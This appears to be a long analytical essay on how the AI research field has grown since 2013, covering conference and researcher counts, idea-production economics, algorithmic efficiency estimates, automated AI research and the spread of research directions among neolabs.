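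ICLR's share has certainly risen. It began as a small meeting on deep learning, which then became the dominant approach in AI, and a paper there now helps people get jobs. Someone who moves to deep learning from an older AI topic, such as knowledge-based systems, may add a paper to ICLR without adding one to the total for AI, whereas a statistician or physicist who moves into AI adds to both. Stanford HAI finds that conferences' share of AI papers fell from 36.6 per cent in 2013 to 23.8 per cent in 2024, so the field as a whole has not shifted from journals to conferences, even though the leading conferences have grown.

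Adding up submissions across conferences counts resubmitted papers more than once. ICLR rejected 8,408 papers in 2026 after review, and authors withdrew another 5,042. If half of those 13,450 papers were resubmitted to ICML, they would make up more than a quarter of its submissions.

Researchers also appear to be writing more papers each. ICML's integrity chairs report that the pool of good reviewers has grown much more slowly than submissions. Most reviewers also publish at these conferences, so this would happen if each researcher submitted more papers. It could also mean that many authors are too new to the field to review well. For its December 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) received 477 workshop proposals, accepted 102, and for the first time barred anyone from organising more than two proposals.

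AI systems make papers quicker to write, but nobody knows how much of the growth in papers this explains. The ICLR organisers found many submissions that cited nonexistent papers, and rejected them without review after people had confirmed the errors. NeurIPS (2026) required position papers, which argue for a point of view, to be substantially written by humans.

AI-written text can't be the whole explanation. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports that submissions to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, rose by only 24 per cent. CVPR authors have the same writing tools, and their deadline was about two months after ICLR's. Something specific to ICLR and ICML, perhaps the popularity of research on language models, must also have contributed.

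### Which measure best tracks research effort

The ideal measure would be the number of people working on AI methods, adjusted for how much compute they have. No public data series closely approximates this.

Publication counts probably understate the growth. They include papers on many topics that have little to do with today's leading systems, and they omit research that companies do not publish. Industry produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, but in 2024 it produced only 11.5 per cent of AI papers with known author affiliations. The number of industry papers among the hundred most cited also fell, from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. When a professor joins a company and stops publishing, the number of papers falls even though she may be doing more research.

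Attendance at an established conference is probably the best public guide to growth. It counts people, so extra papers and AI-written text do not affect it much. NeurIPS attendance grew thirteenfold between 2013 and 2025, and doubled between 2019 and 2025. But recruiters and beginners also attend, and a conference attracts a larger share of the field as it becomes more famous. Single years can also mislead. ICML had 6,483 participants in 2019 and just over 8,000 in 2025. Attendance then nearly tripled to more than 22,000 in 2026, when the conference met in Seoul and sold out for the first time, but the number of researchers cannot have grown that much in a year.

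The number of people doing AI research has therefore probably grown more than 2.5-fold since 2013, and perhaps as much as 13-fold. Corporate AI investment grew 40-fold between 2013 and 2025, about three times as much as the number of people even if that number grew 13-fold.

### The figure of 30,000 to 100,000

People who write about AI risk often say that there are between 30,000 and 100,000 capabilities researchers in the world, usually to show how few people work on safety by comparison. This range does not seem to come from an actual count.

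In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on safety at OpenAI, suggested that there were plausibly 100,000 capabilities researchers and said that 30,000 people had attended ICML alone. The first figure is a guess, and the second conflicts with ICML's records, in which the highest attendance before 2026 was 10,806, at the virtual meeting of 2020. Aschenbrenner may have relied on another series, such as Stanford HAI's, which has a large spike for ICML in 2021, though the organisers put attendance that year at 8,863.

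The range could still be about right. NeurIPS had about 26,000 participants in 2025, and the 16 conferences that Stanford HAI tracks had about 101,000 in total, although many people attend more than one. If one in ten of the authors and inventors in Zeki's data worked on general capabilities, there would be about 52,000 outside China. But the share is unknown, and a broader definition could easily give several hundred thousand. Any ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers depends heavily on the definition used, especially if safety researchers are defined strictly and capabilities researchers loosely.

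### Where the researchers come from

New doctorates explain only a small part of the growth. The *AI Talent Report*, by President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, finds that American universities awarded 48 per cent more doctorates in AI-relevant subjects in 2022 than in 2010. These subjects include mechanical engineering and other fields whose graduates work on chips and data centres. Only 205 of the 2022 doctorates were in artificial intelligence by name, and 1,484 were in computer science.

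Demand for AI skills grew much faster than the number of relevant doctorates. Job advertisements asking for AI skills rose by 257 per cent between 2015 and 2023, compared with 52 per cent for all advertisements. Doctorates relevant to AI software rose by about 22 per cent between 2015 and 2022, or 2.9 per cent a year. Employers could fill the new jobs only by hiring people with less formal training, from abroad, or from other fields. OpenAI has hired some researchers straight from secondary school.

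It takes five years or more to train a new doctoral student, but a physicist or software engineer who switches to AI can start contributing much sooner. Forecasts based only on the number of doctorates could therefore underestimate how quickly funding can increase the supply of researchers. Some of the people who switch will be less productive than those already in the field, at least at first.

### From universities to companies

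Many researchers already in the field have moved to companies, and a growing share of new graduates start there. According to the annual Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments, 40.9 per cent of new AI doctorates went into industry in 2011 and 41.6 per cent into academia. By 2022 the figures were 70.7 and 20 per cent. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that industry's share of new AI doctorates rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020.

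Professors have also left universities for companies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, Gofman and Jin document departures from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, and find that students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. A professor who moves to a company usually gains compute and engineering help, while the university loses some of its ability to train new researchers. The move does not add to the number of researchers, but it may speed up research in the short run and slow the field's growth later.

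Companies attract these people partly with pay. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that labour makes up 29 to 49 per cent of the total costs of laboratories that train frontier models, and cites a survey in which AI salaries rose by 10 to 13 per cent between 2021 and 2022. In June 2025, Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of 100 million dollars. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and that the sums were not simply signing bonuses. The New York Times later reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about 250 million dollars over four years.

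Such pay can make sense for a company with a very large compute budget. Someone who makes a billion dollars' worth of training 5 per cent more efficient saves 50 million dollars. But an offer that moves a researcher from OpenAI to Meta adds nobody to the field. If companies double what they spend on researchers and the supply rises by only 20 per cent, average pay goes up by 67 per cent, and most of the extra money goes to higher pay rather than more research time. Very high pay is therefore a sign that money has been growing faster than the supply of experienced people, although it should also attract more newcomers.

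### Migration to the United States

American AI research depends heavily on people from abroad. In 2022, 59 per cent of the doctorates that American universities awarded in AI-relevant subjects went to non-citizens. In other subjects the share has been about 20 per cent since the early 2000s.

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. The accompanying chart, however, shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. On that measure, the United States gained 324.6 people at its peak in 2022 and 26.0 in 2025. Net flow can fall because fewer people arrive, more people leave, or both.

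The figures are twelve-month averages, and the published values for 2025 are all multiples of one-twelfth, so they are almost certainly in people per month. If so, the net gain was about 3,900 people a year at the peak and 312 in 2025, or about 1.8 per cent and 0.14 per cent of the 220,520 authors and inventors already in the country. Over one or two years this decline hardly changes the size of the American field, but over ten years it could leave the field tens of thousands of people smaller than if the peak rate had continued.

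The number of researchers arriving in the United States can also fall without reducing the number worldwide. India had the largest net loss in 2025, about 17 people a month, and Canada lost about seven, while the United Kingdom gained five and Saudi Arabia three. Someone who stays in Bangalore or moves to London instead of San Francisco may continue the same research, often for a different employer and with less compute.

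## Whether more researchers and money produce more techniques

AI research has far more people and money than it had in 2013, but it may not be finding new techniques proportionally faster. Newcomers may repeat what others are already doing, the easiest discoveries may be gone, and researchers without compute may be unable to test their ideas. Economists use a standard equation to describe duplicated work and the growing difficulty of discovery.

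### A model of idea production

The economist Charles Jones proposed the equation in 1995 for the productivity of a whole economy, and later researchers applied it to single technologies. For AI it reads:

g = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI methods, and g is its growth rate. If researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the compute, A doubles. L is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and the constant θ sets the overall pace.

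The exponent λ describes how well research divides among people. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If λ is below 1, it less than doubles the pace, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, a field that grows tenfold makes progress 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as fast at first.

The exponent β describes how difficulty changes as methods improve. If β is above 0, ideas get harder to find, so the same number of researchers achieves a lower growth rate as A rises. If β is below 0, earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

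Suppose that λ and β are both 0.5 and that a small field improves its methods by 20 per cent a year. Increasing the number of researchers tenfold initially raises the rate to 63 per cent. After about seven years, methods are ten times as efficient as at the start and the rate has fallen back to 20 per cent, so the field now needs ten times as many people to improve as fast as it originally did. Without the extra researchers, methods would by then be 2.8 times as efficient as at the start and improving by 12 per cent a year.

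The ratio λ/β, or r, is the returns to research. If research input grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. If r is 0.5, for example, a field that adds 10 per cent more researchers every year can sustain 5 per cent annual growth in efficiency. After a one-off tenfold increase in research input, methods eventually become 10^r times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, which is 1.8 times if r is 0.25 and 10 times if r is 1.

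The equation measures efficiency, but the argument about risk depends on the number of techniques. If ideas get harder to find because each improvement is smaller, a growing field could produce more techniques every year while efficiency grew no faster. If each improvement instead takes more work, the number of techniques found each year could stay flat. A technique can also be dangerous without making training more efficient. Estimates of r are therefore only indirect evidence for the premise that a larger field finds more techniques.

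### Evidence from other technologies

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with the growth it achieved in a range of industries, products and firms. Growth per researcher fell sharply as effort rose substantially. The best-known case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the time of the study, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

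Over a little more than four decades, the number of chip researchers grew by about 7 per cent a year and chip density by about 35 per cent. Dividing the second rate by the first gives an r of about 5, which is very high. These figures show that ideas in chip-making got harder to find, but not that the extra researchers achieved little. Without them, chip density would presumably have doubled more slowly.

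Returns look much lower for the US economy as a whole. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research input by 5.15 per cent. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β implies an r of about 0.32. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a version of the equation with random variation to the same data and got about 0.25. They also found that the data barely support the equation. Research and productivity both rose so smoothly that, for estimating λ and β separately, the 66 yearly observations are about as informative as three independent ones. A statistical test could not rule out that research had no effect (p = 0.13).

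Software gives a closer comparison with AI. Erdil and colleagues had the best data for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers. The researchers used the number of tests completed per day as the input and the program's gain in efficiency between 2013 and 2024 as the output. They estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. This time the input had a statistically significant effect (p = 0.004). Dividing the growth rates, as in the calculation for chips, would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times as high, so that shortcut can be badly wrong. Volunteers may run more tests when a promising idea appears, in which case progress partly causes the input.

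For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement over a period of years. They measured research input by counting the people who had published papers on each subject.

| Field | Middle estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints) | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
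| Reinforcement learning (how little practice a system needs) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges are wide because each estimate combines a single observation with starting assumptions. The estimates also depend on who is counted as a researcher. In a young field, a narrow count starts near zero and grows very fast, which makes returns look low, while a broad count makes them look higher. Even so, most of the middle estimates for software are far above the figure for the whole economy. Software developers can test a change within hours and use it without building a factory.

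There is less evidence on duplication alone. Erdil and colleagues cite a statistical review of earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers at any one time. If AI had the chess program's λ of 0.39, the 2.5-fold to 13-fold growth in researchers since 2013 would make progress 1.4 to 2.7 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

### How fast AI methods have improved

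Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in AI by how much the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites two well-known estimates, one by Hernandez and Brown from image recognition and one by Ho and colleagues from hundreds of language models. It also builds its own estimate from experiments on individual techniques. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent figure for the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The yearly factors below are calculated from the totals.

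| Estimate | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (Hernandez and Brown) | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Language models (Ho and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Language models (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2012–2023 | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Matching GPT-2 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2019–2026 | 700-fold | 2.5-fold |

Small differences between these yearly rates add up to a large gap over a decade. Ho and colleagues' figure may be too high. Later models used both better methods and more compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate, and one critic thinks correcting for this could cut the estimate by about a factor of ten. None of the figures includes improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason at length. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites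 an informal estimate by Anthropic that such improvements add another threefold gain each year.

To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component at a time in a small Transformer and measured how much more or less compute it needed. Most changes altered the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the usual design for language models before the Transformer. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted 21.7 times, but the effects overlapped.

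The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at an easy level of performance to 29-fold at a harder one. Extending this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. A better way to divide compute between larger models and more training text, published in 2022, gives a further 3.7-fold gain. These two innovations account for 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts equally.

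The largest Transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, so the 352-fold figure depends on a very long extrapolation, and a small error in the trend would change it a great deal. The study also ends in 2023 and omits most later work on reasoning. But the finding that most changes bring small gains comes from direct measurement, and it suggests that the number of new techniques is a poor measure of how much they matter.

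Techniques that save more compute on larger models also complicate the link between researchers and progress, because measured efficiency then rises whenever budgets grow, even if nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the apparently steady flow of discoveries may reflect the growth of training compute, which rose about fourfold a year for notable models. But researchers still had to invent the Transformer before larger budgets could increase its savings. If an innovation of that size came once every ten years, a tenfold larger field with λ = 0.5 would at first find one about every three years. Two large innovations are far too few to test this.

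We can't say much about r for AI without agreement on the right measure of input. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, dividing its growth rate by that of NeurIPS attendance gives an r of about 4, while dividing by that of training compute gives about 0.65. A larger field may therefore have had a very large effect or a modest one.

Estimates suggest that the efficiency of language models grew at about the same yearly rate between 2019 and 2026 as between 2012 and 2023, though many more people were working on AI by 2026. The two estimates come from different methods, so the comparison is loose. If it is right, AI resembles chip-making, where growth in the field sustained the pace of progress without raising it. The field's growth in the early 2020s would still matter for risk, because progress would have been slower without it.

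### Whether people or compute are scarce

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the numbers of AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, while American computing resources have doubled about every two. They explain the gap with a formula in which research output is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.2 multiplied by labour raised to the power 0.8. If labour stays constant, five doublings of compute in ten years double output once. Doubling compute alone raises output by 15 per cent, and doubling labour alone by 74 per cent.

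If the formula is right, people are by far the scarcer input. But Douglas and Verstyuk took the figure of 0.8 from payroll's share of value added in the American research and development industry, not from research results. That share matches labour's contribution only under assumptions such as competitive markets. Epoch AI estimates that research staff account for a smaller share of the cost of developing frontier models, between 29 and 49 per cent. By the same reasoning, doubling the staff would raise output by only 22 to 40 per cent. Scores on AI benchmarks, or standard tests, have also improved much faster than the formula predicts, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years by Douglas and Verstyuk's measures.

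How much extra staff help also depends on whether skilled researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They may be able to design better experiments or learn enough from small ones. But if they must eventually test a method on a very large model to show that it works, adding staff will only make the wait for compute longer.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily compute can replace researchers. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years. If developers can easily replace people with compute, they should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly they responded. A σ above 1 means compute and people can largely replace each other, while a σ near 0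 means that more of one is almost useless without more of the other.

Whitfill and Wu's basic model gave a σ of 2.58. They then allowed for the growing size of the leading models, since a useful experiment now takes more compute than in 2016. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two results imply very different returns to hiring. Suppose that people and compute carry equal weight in the model, and that a developer hires ten times as many researchers without buying any chips. Its effective research effort rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58, 3.2-fold if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is 0.

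Neither result is reliable. The data had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the staff numbers included people who did no research. The researchers also assumed that every company always spent a third as much compute on research experiments as on training, which they warn could badly distort the second version. OpenAI probably spent much more compute on experiments than on training in 2024, since Epoch AI found that final training runs took only a minority of its research and development compute. There is also no reason to think the ratio stayed the same for a decade.

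Some research needs few chips, and a university group can think of a new component and test it on a small model. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable changes may look modest at that scale, so a group without much compute could discover an important technique and not recognise it. Since most researchers work outside the best-equipped laboratories, growth in headcount probably overstates growth in effective research. The leading developers have spent money on both staff and compute, and their compute has grown faster, so a shortage of experiments is less likely to have cancelled the effect of hiring there.

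### Whether the best researchers would have joined anyway

A few researchers have far more good ideas than the rest. If they were interested enough in AI to join without the money, the boom mainly brought in less productive people. For example, if 10,000 early researchers have one useful idea each per year and 90,000 newcomers have 0.3 each, the field is ten times as large but produces only 3.7 times as many ideas. In data on the whole field, this would look the same as duplicated work with a λ of 0.57.

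The objection is probably partly right, but it exaggerates how reliably the most able people joined the field early. Someone who was twelve in 2013 could not have joined then, however talented. Others had to choose between AI and physics or finance, and high pay must have changed some of those decisions. Money also makes the early researchers more productive because it pays for chips and engineers. The objection is a reason to expect a smaller effect from the boom, but the effect would be close to zero only if the field had already attracted almost everyone able.

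### Two claims that research is slowing

Chu and Evans (2021) argued in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* that large fields renew their leading ideas more slowly. They studied citations across many fields and found that when very many papers appear each year, readers tend to rely on already famous work, so a new idea has trouble attracting enough attention to displace an old one. AI fits this description in some ways. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, still underlies today's language models, although the number of AI papers has grown greatly since then.

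Yet citations are a poor measure of how quickly techniques spread in AI. A developer has reason to adopt a method that cuts its training costs by a tenth, whether or not the inventors are well known, and can check the saving by experiment. A dominant design can also last because it works well. Chu and Evans's finding is some evidence that a larger field will replace its paradigm, the set of techniques behind most leading systems, less often than its size suggests. It is much weaker evidence that the field will produce fewer techniques within the paradigm, and some of those techniques could also be dangerous.

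El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, infers diminishing returns from scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects. The best score rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 but by only 3.6 in 2025. By his figures, yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion over roughly the same years.

The gains are smaller partly because no model can score more than 100 per cent on the test. A model that goes from 44 to 60.1 per cent eliminates 29 per cent of its mistakes. One that goes from 90 to 93.6 per cent eliminates 36 per cent of them, though its score rises by less than a quarter as much. These starting scores are illustrative. The spending series is also weak, because it comes mostly from firms that track investment deals, and most money invested in AI companies does not pay for research. Returns may well be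 diminishing, as they have in chip-making, but we cannot establish that from a test with a maximum score.

### AI systems as researchers

Almost all of the research labour behind these estimates was human. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI systems contributed none before 2025, but the same assumption would not hold for 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

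People still supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The figure also measures a share of the work rather than of the discoveries. Fixing a hundred software faults takes a lot of time but may produce no new knowledge. El Louadi argued in late 2025 that people had conceived every major advance in AI design since 2023. AI systems had already made smaller discoveries by then. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1 per cent.

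If Claude's work would otherwise have taken 26 per cent of the staff's time, and supervising it took none, Anthropic's staff could do 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much as before. Anthropic would in effect have gained 35 per cent more researchers in six months, whereas attendance at NeurIPS has grown by about 24 per cent a year. The true gain is smaller if people spend much of their time checking Claude's work, and could be larger if Claude also does useful work that nobody would have had time for.

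Outside evidence on productivity is patchy. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop with staff from frontier developers and other experts. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks AI models did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier developer was using AI to create about a thousand practice environments for training future models. But the report also cites a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and the participants disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level off. The models have improved a great deal since the workshop.

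AI systems that do research could change the idea production model fundamentally, because progress in AI would increase research input. Suppose AI systems could do everything that human researchers do, and that a given stock of chips could run twice as many of them whenever efficiency doubled. Research input, L, would then grow in proportion to efficiency, A, so the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ were greater than β, that is, if r were above 1, the growth rate would keep rising even if nobody hired another person or bought another chip. Erdil and colleagues' estimates of r for software fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error.

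This result also requires that thinking can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, a fixed stock of research compute stops the acceleration unless ideas get easier to find as methods improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is today. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They put the actual gain at about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They call the calculation rough and find that the gain has been increasing, so they do not rule out crossing the threshold soon.

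How much new human researchers matter now depends on what AI systems still cannot do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* claims that the total thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people. If AI can take over every research task, the number of human researchers will soon matter very little, and the money spent on chips will largely determine the size of the research effort.

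Some research tasks may remain with people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another, some of which only humans can do. The human share shrinks as AI improves, but while it is substantial, the slowest human task limits how fast the rest can go, and anyone who can do that task becomes more valuable. According to Toner and colleagues, AI helped most with engineering in mid-2025. If choosing experiments and judging their results remain human tasks for longer than engineering does, a few hundred more people with good judgement could speed up research more than many thousands more programmers.

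## Whether new techniques come from more places

The argument's third premise is that techniques now come from more independent places. Counting organisations can't settle this, because many firms can pursue the same idea. If fifty companies train language models by similar methods, a fifty-first may improve them further but will probably not find anything very different. The fifty would also probably all get stuck at the same point, because they share the same assumptions.

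One way to count research directions is to weight them by effort. If s is a direction's share of all research effort, the effective number of directions is 1/Σs², where Σs² is the sum of the squared shares. Six equal directions give 6. If one direction takes 90 per cent of the effort and five others take 2 per cent each, the result is about 1.2.

Figures in Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* allow a crude estimate for AI. Radical Ventures, an investment firm with stakes in many of the companies it describes, says frontier developers have raised nearly 400 billion dollars and neolabs that aim at general intelligence have raised 15 billion. It also lists six technical directions among neolabs. If the frontier developers all followed one direction and the neolabs split their money equally among the six others, the effective number of directions would be about 1.1, compared with a simple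 count of seven.

Weighting research by money makes the field look more uniform than it is, because frontier developers run side projects and a new idea may need few chips in its first year. In May 2025, Google DeepMind demonstrated an experimental diffusion language model, which writes a whole block of text at once and then refines it. The usual kind of language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. In the *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs*, Radical Ventures' partners call diffusion language models a direction that big laboratories are unlikely to pursue, because their existing methods work so well.

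### Evidence of concentration

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6 per cent, and universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11, together 44 per cent of the list if no model is counted twice. The 28 private investments of over a billion dollars that year also suggest that AI development is concentrated.

Epoch AI chooses the models on its notable list by hand, using criteria such as record performance, historical importance or many citations. The list is a fairly good record of who builds important systems, but a weaker record of who invents techniques. For example, a doctoral student whose training method is used in ten companies' models may never appear on it.

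In *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos sorted AI preprints by topic and measured the variety of the research by how evenly the papers covered the topics and how much the topics differed. Despite the title, they mainly found that variety had stopped growing, although the number of papers was rising fast. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers and had more influence on later work. They concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute.

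The study predates ChatGPT, and a repeat would miss much of what leading companies do, because they now publish less. The study also measures topics, so a hundred applications of one method could look like variety. But there are good reasons to think the pressure it describes has continued. A researcher who joins the dominant approach finds ready-made software, colleagues who understand the work, and employers who want it. The approach also suits the available chips. The computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" to describe how an idea may win over a better one because it runs better on those chips.

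### Evidence of spread

The number of newly funded AI companies rose by 71 per cent in 2025. Most of them probably apply AI to some business problem and will never publish a training method. The rise may also partly reflect a change in what new companies call themselves. The law firm Cravath (2026) reports that, across all industries, the number of companies raising venture capital for the first time stayed fairly flat for much of 2025, though very large AI deals pushed the money they raised to a record. If the number of AI companies rose that much while the total hardly changed, some founders who would once have started an ordinary software company must have started an AI company instead.

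China offers stronger evidence of spread. Chinese organisations produced 30 notable models in 2025 and American ones 50, and the number of Chinese papers among the hundred most-cited in AI rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 and estimated that it was three to six months behind the leading systems. That is the company's own estimate, and a few months matter more when models improve quickly. Still, a gap of half a year suggests that a small group of American companies could not keep a technique to themselves for long.

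Like American developers, Chinese developers mostly train large language models based on the Transformer. Much of their best-known research makes these models cheaper, and American export controls give them a reason to do this by limiting their access to the best chips. China has therefore added many capable organisations under a different government and a steady supply of techniques, but few new research directions.

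Some governments are trying to widen the range of AI research. The German innovation agency SPRIND wants to create three European frontier laboratories, and its *1st stage of the Challenge* excludes incremental improvements to existing designs. In Britain, Sovereign AI's *Request for Founders* asks for new architectures, new training paradigms and methods that do not need the budget of a giant cloud company. Both programmes are based on the assumption that the market underfunds such work, which fits Klinger and colleagues' findings. The programmes could give dozens of European researchers a chance to develop a method that OpenAI or Google would have ignored.

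### How many neolabs there are

Neolabs are the most likely source of new directions. Latent Space's *The Agent Labs Thesis* credits the term to the journalist Steph Palazzolo, who used it for companies using approaches that OpenAI and Anthropic had overlooked. Investors have since applied it much more loosely.

The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, with 23 billion dollars between them, according to *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026). The venture capital firm Leonis Capital counted 119 that had raised 94.3 billion dollars since 2024, in a report that Sina Finance carried in Chinese translation in September 2026. Both averages are about 790 million dollars per company, so almost all of the difference in money comes from the number of companies included.

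Singh describes neolabs as independent research laboratories founded by researchers who left established technology companies to pursue long-term breakthroughs. Leonis Capital's list covers many more kinds of business, including humanoid robots, drug discovery, autonomous military systems and video generation. It also selects companies by when they raised money rather than when they were founded, so it includes Mistral, which dates from 2023 and already earns about $400 million a year. Another 15 companies on the list disclose some revenue.

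A single company can also change the totals a great deal. *The Virgin Unicorns* counts only 12 AI laboratories without products but finds they have raised over 29 billion dollars, more than The Economist's 29 combined. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos helped found, raised 16.2 billion of that. If The Economist's total includes the 8 billion dollars it reports for Safe Superintelligence, it can't also include Prometheus, because only 15 billion remains for all the other companies.

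A count of neolabs in the dozens is more useful than 119 for judging where new techniques come from, since a maker of humanoid robots may buy its language model from another company. Growth has been very fast by any definition. Radical Ventures, which counts more than 40 neolabs, finds that venture funding for model developers outside the frontier group was below $1 billion a quarter until early 2024. Neolabs then raised roughly $37 billion in one year.

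### What six of them are trying

Safe Superintelligence has revealed the least. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning a system that surpasses people at most intellectual tasks. He said in November 2025 that he had some promising ideas to investigate, and that AI was returning to an "age of research" after five years of making models bigger, as Kate Clark reported in Mint. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the company has moved away from language models.

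AMI Labs has openly moved away from language models. Its founder, Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, says that nobody will reach human-level AI with them. The company works on world models, which predict what will happen next in an environment rather than the next word. In the designs that LeCun and his colleagues published at Meta, a system receives part of an image or video and predicts an abstract summary of the rest, which can leave out unpredictable details such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

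David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence rejects a different part of the standard recipe, the reliance on human data. Silver calls such data a fossil fuel and wants systems to learn from their own experience. At DeepMind he led work on AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Games suit this method because they have exact rules and a definite result. It is unknown whether the method can work for tasks without a clear score, such as running a company.

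The founders of Flapping Airplanes want to train models on much less data. The company had 11 employees in January 2026, one of them still at secondary school, and it deliberately recruits young people rather than famous researchers. It later raised a billion dollars with no product on sale, according to Ámbito's *Neolabs*. It now also aims to use less compute. A method like this could still produce a language model, but at a lower cost.

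Radical Ventures says Recursive Superintelligence is one of the companies working on recursive self-improvement, in which a model proposes changes to its own design and builds them into its successor. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026 to do something similar for research in general. It plans to use frontier AI models to propose experiments, run thousands of them in parallel and learn from the results, starting with machine learning. Its plan therefore depends on language models improving, whereas AMI Labs expects them to reach a limit.

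The six have offered little public evidence so far. Safe Superintelligence deliberately releases nothing. AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence can point to results their founders published at Meta and DeepMind. Discovery Loop claims to have completed more than 5,000 automated rounds of improvement and is sharing early results with a few companies. Dean says his staff are at least ten times as productive as people in other organisations he knows, but Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) notes that he published no data for this.

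*The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, compares six of the richest neolabs. Only Thinking Machines and Reflection AI had released a foundation model by late October 2026, and neither model came close to the top five on a widely used index. FutureSearch gives Safe Superintelligence an even chance of having a frontier model by April 2031 and AMI Labs an even chance by June 2039, with very wide margins on both dates. It argues that OpenAI or Anthropic will build superintelligence before any neolab has anything serious.

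That forecast has less bearing on premise 3 than it seems to. A neolab could discover an important technique without having the compute to build a leading model with it. OpenAI could then use the technique by reading a paper, hiring the inventors or buying the company.

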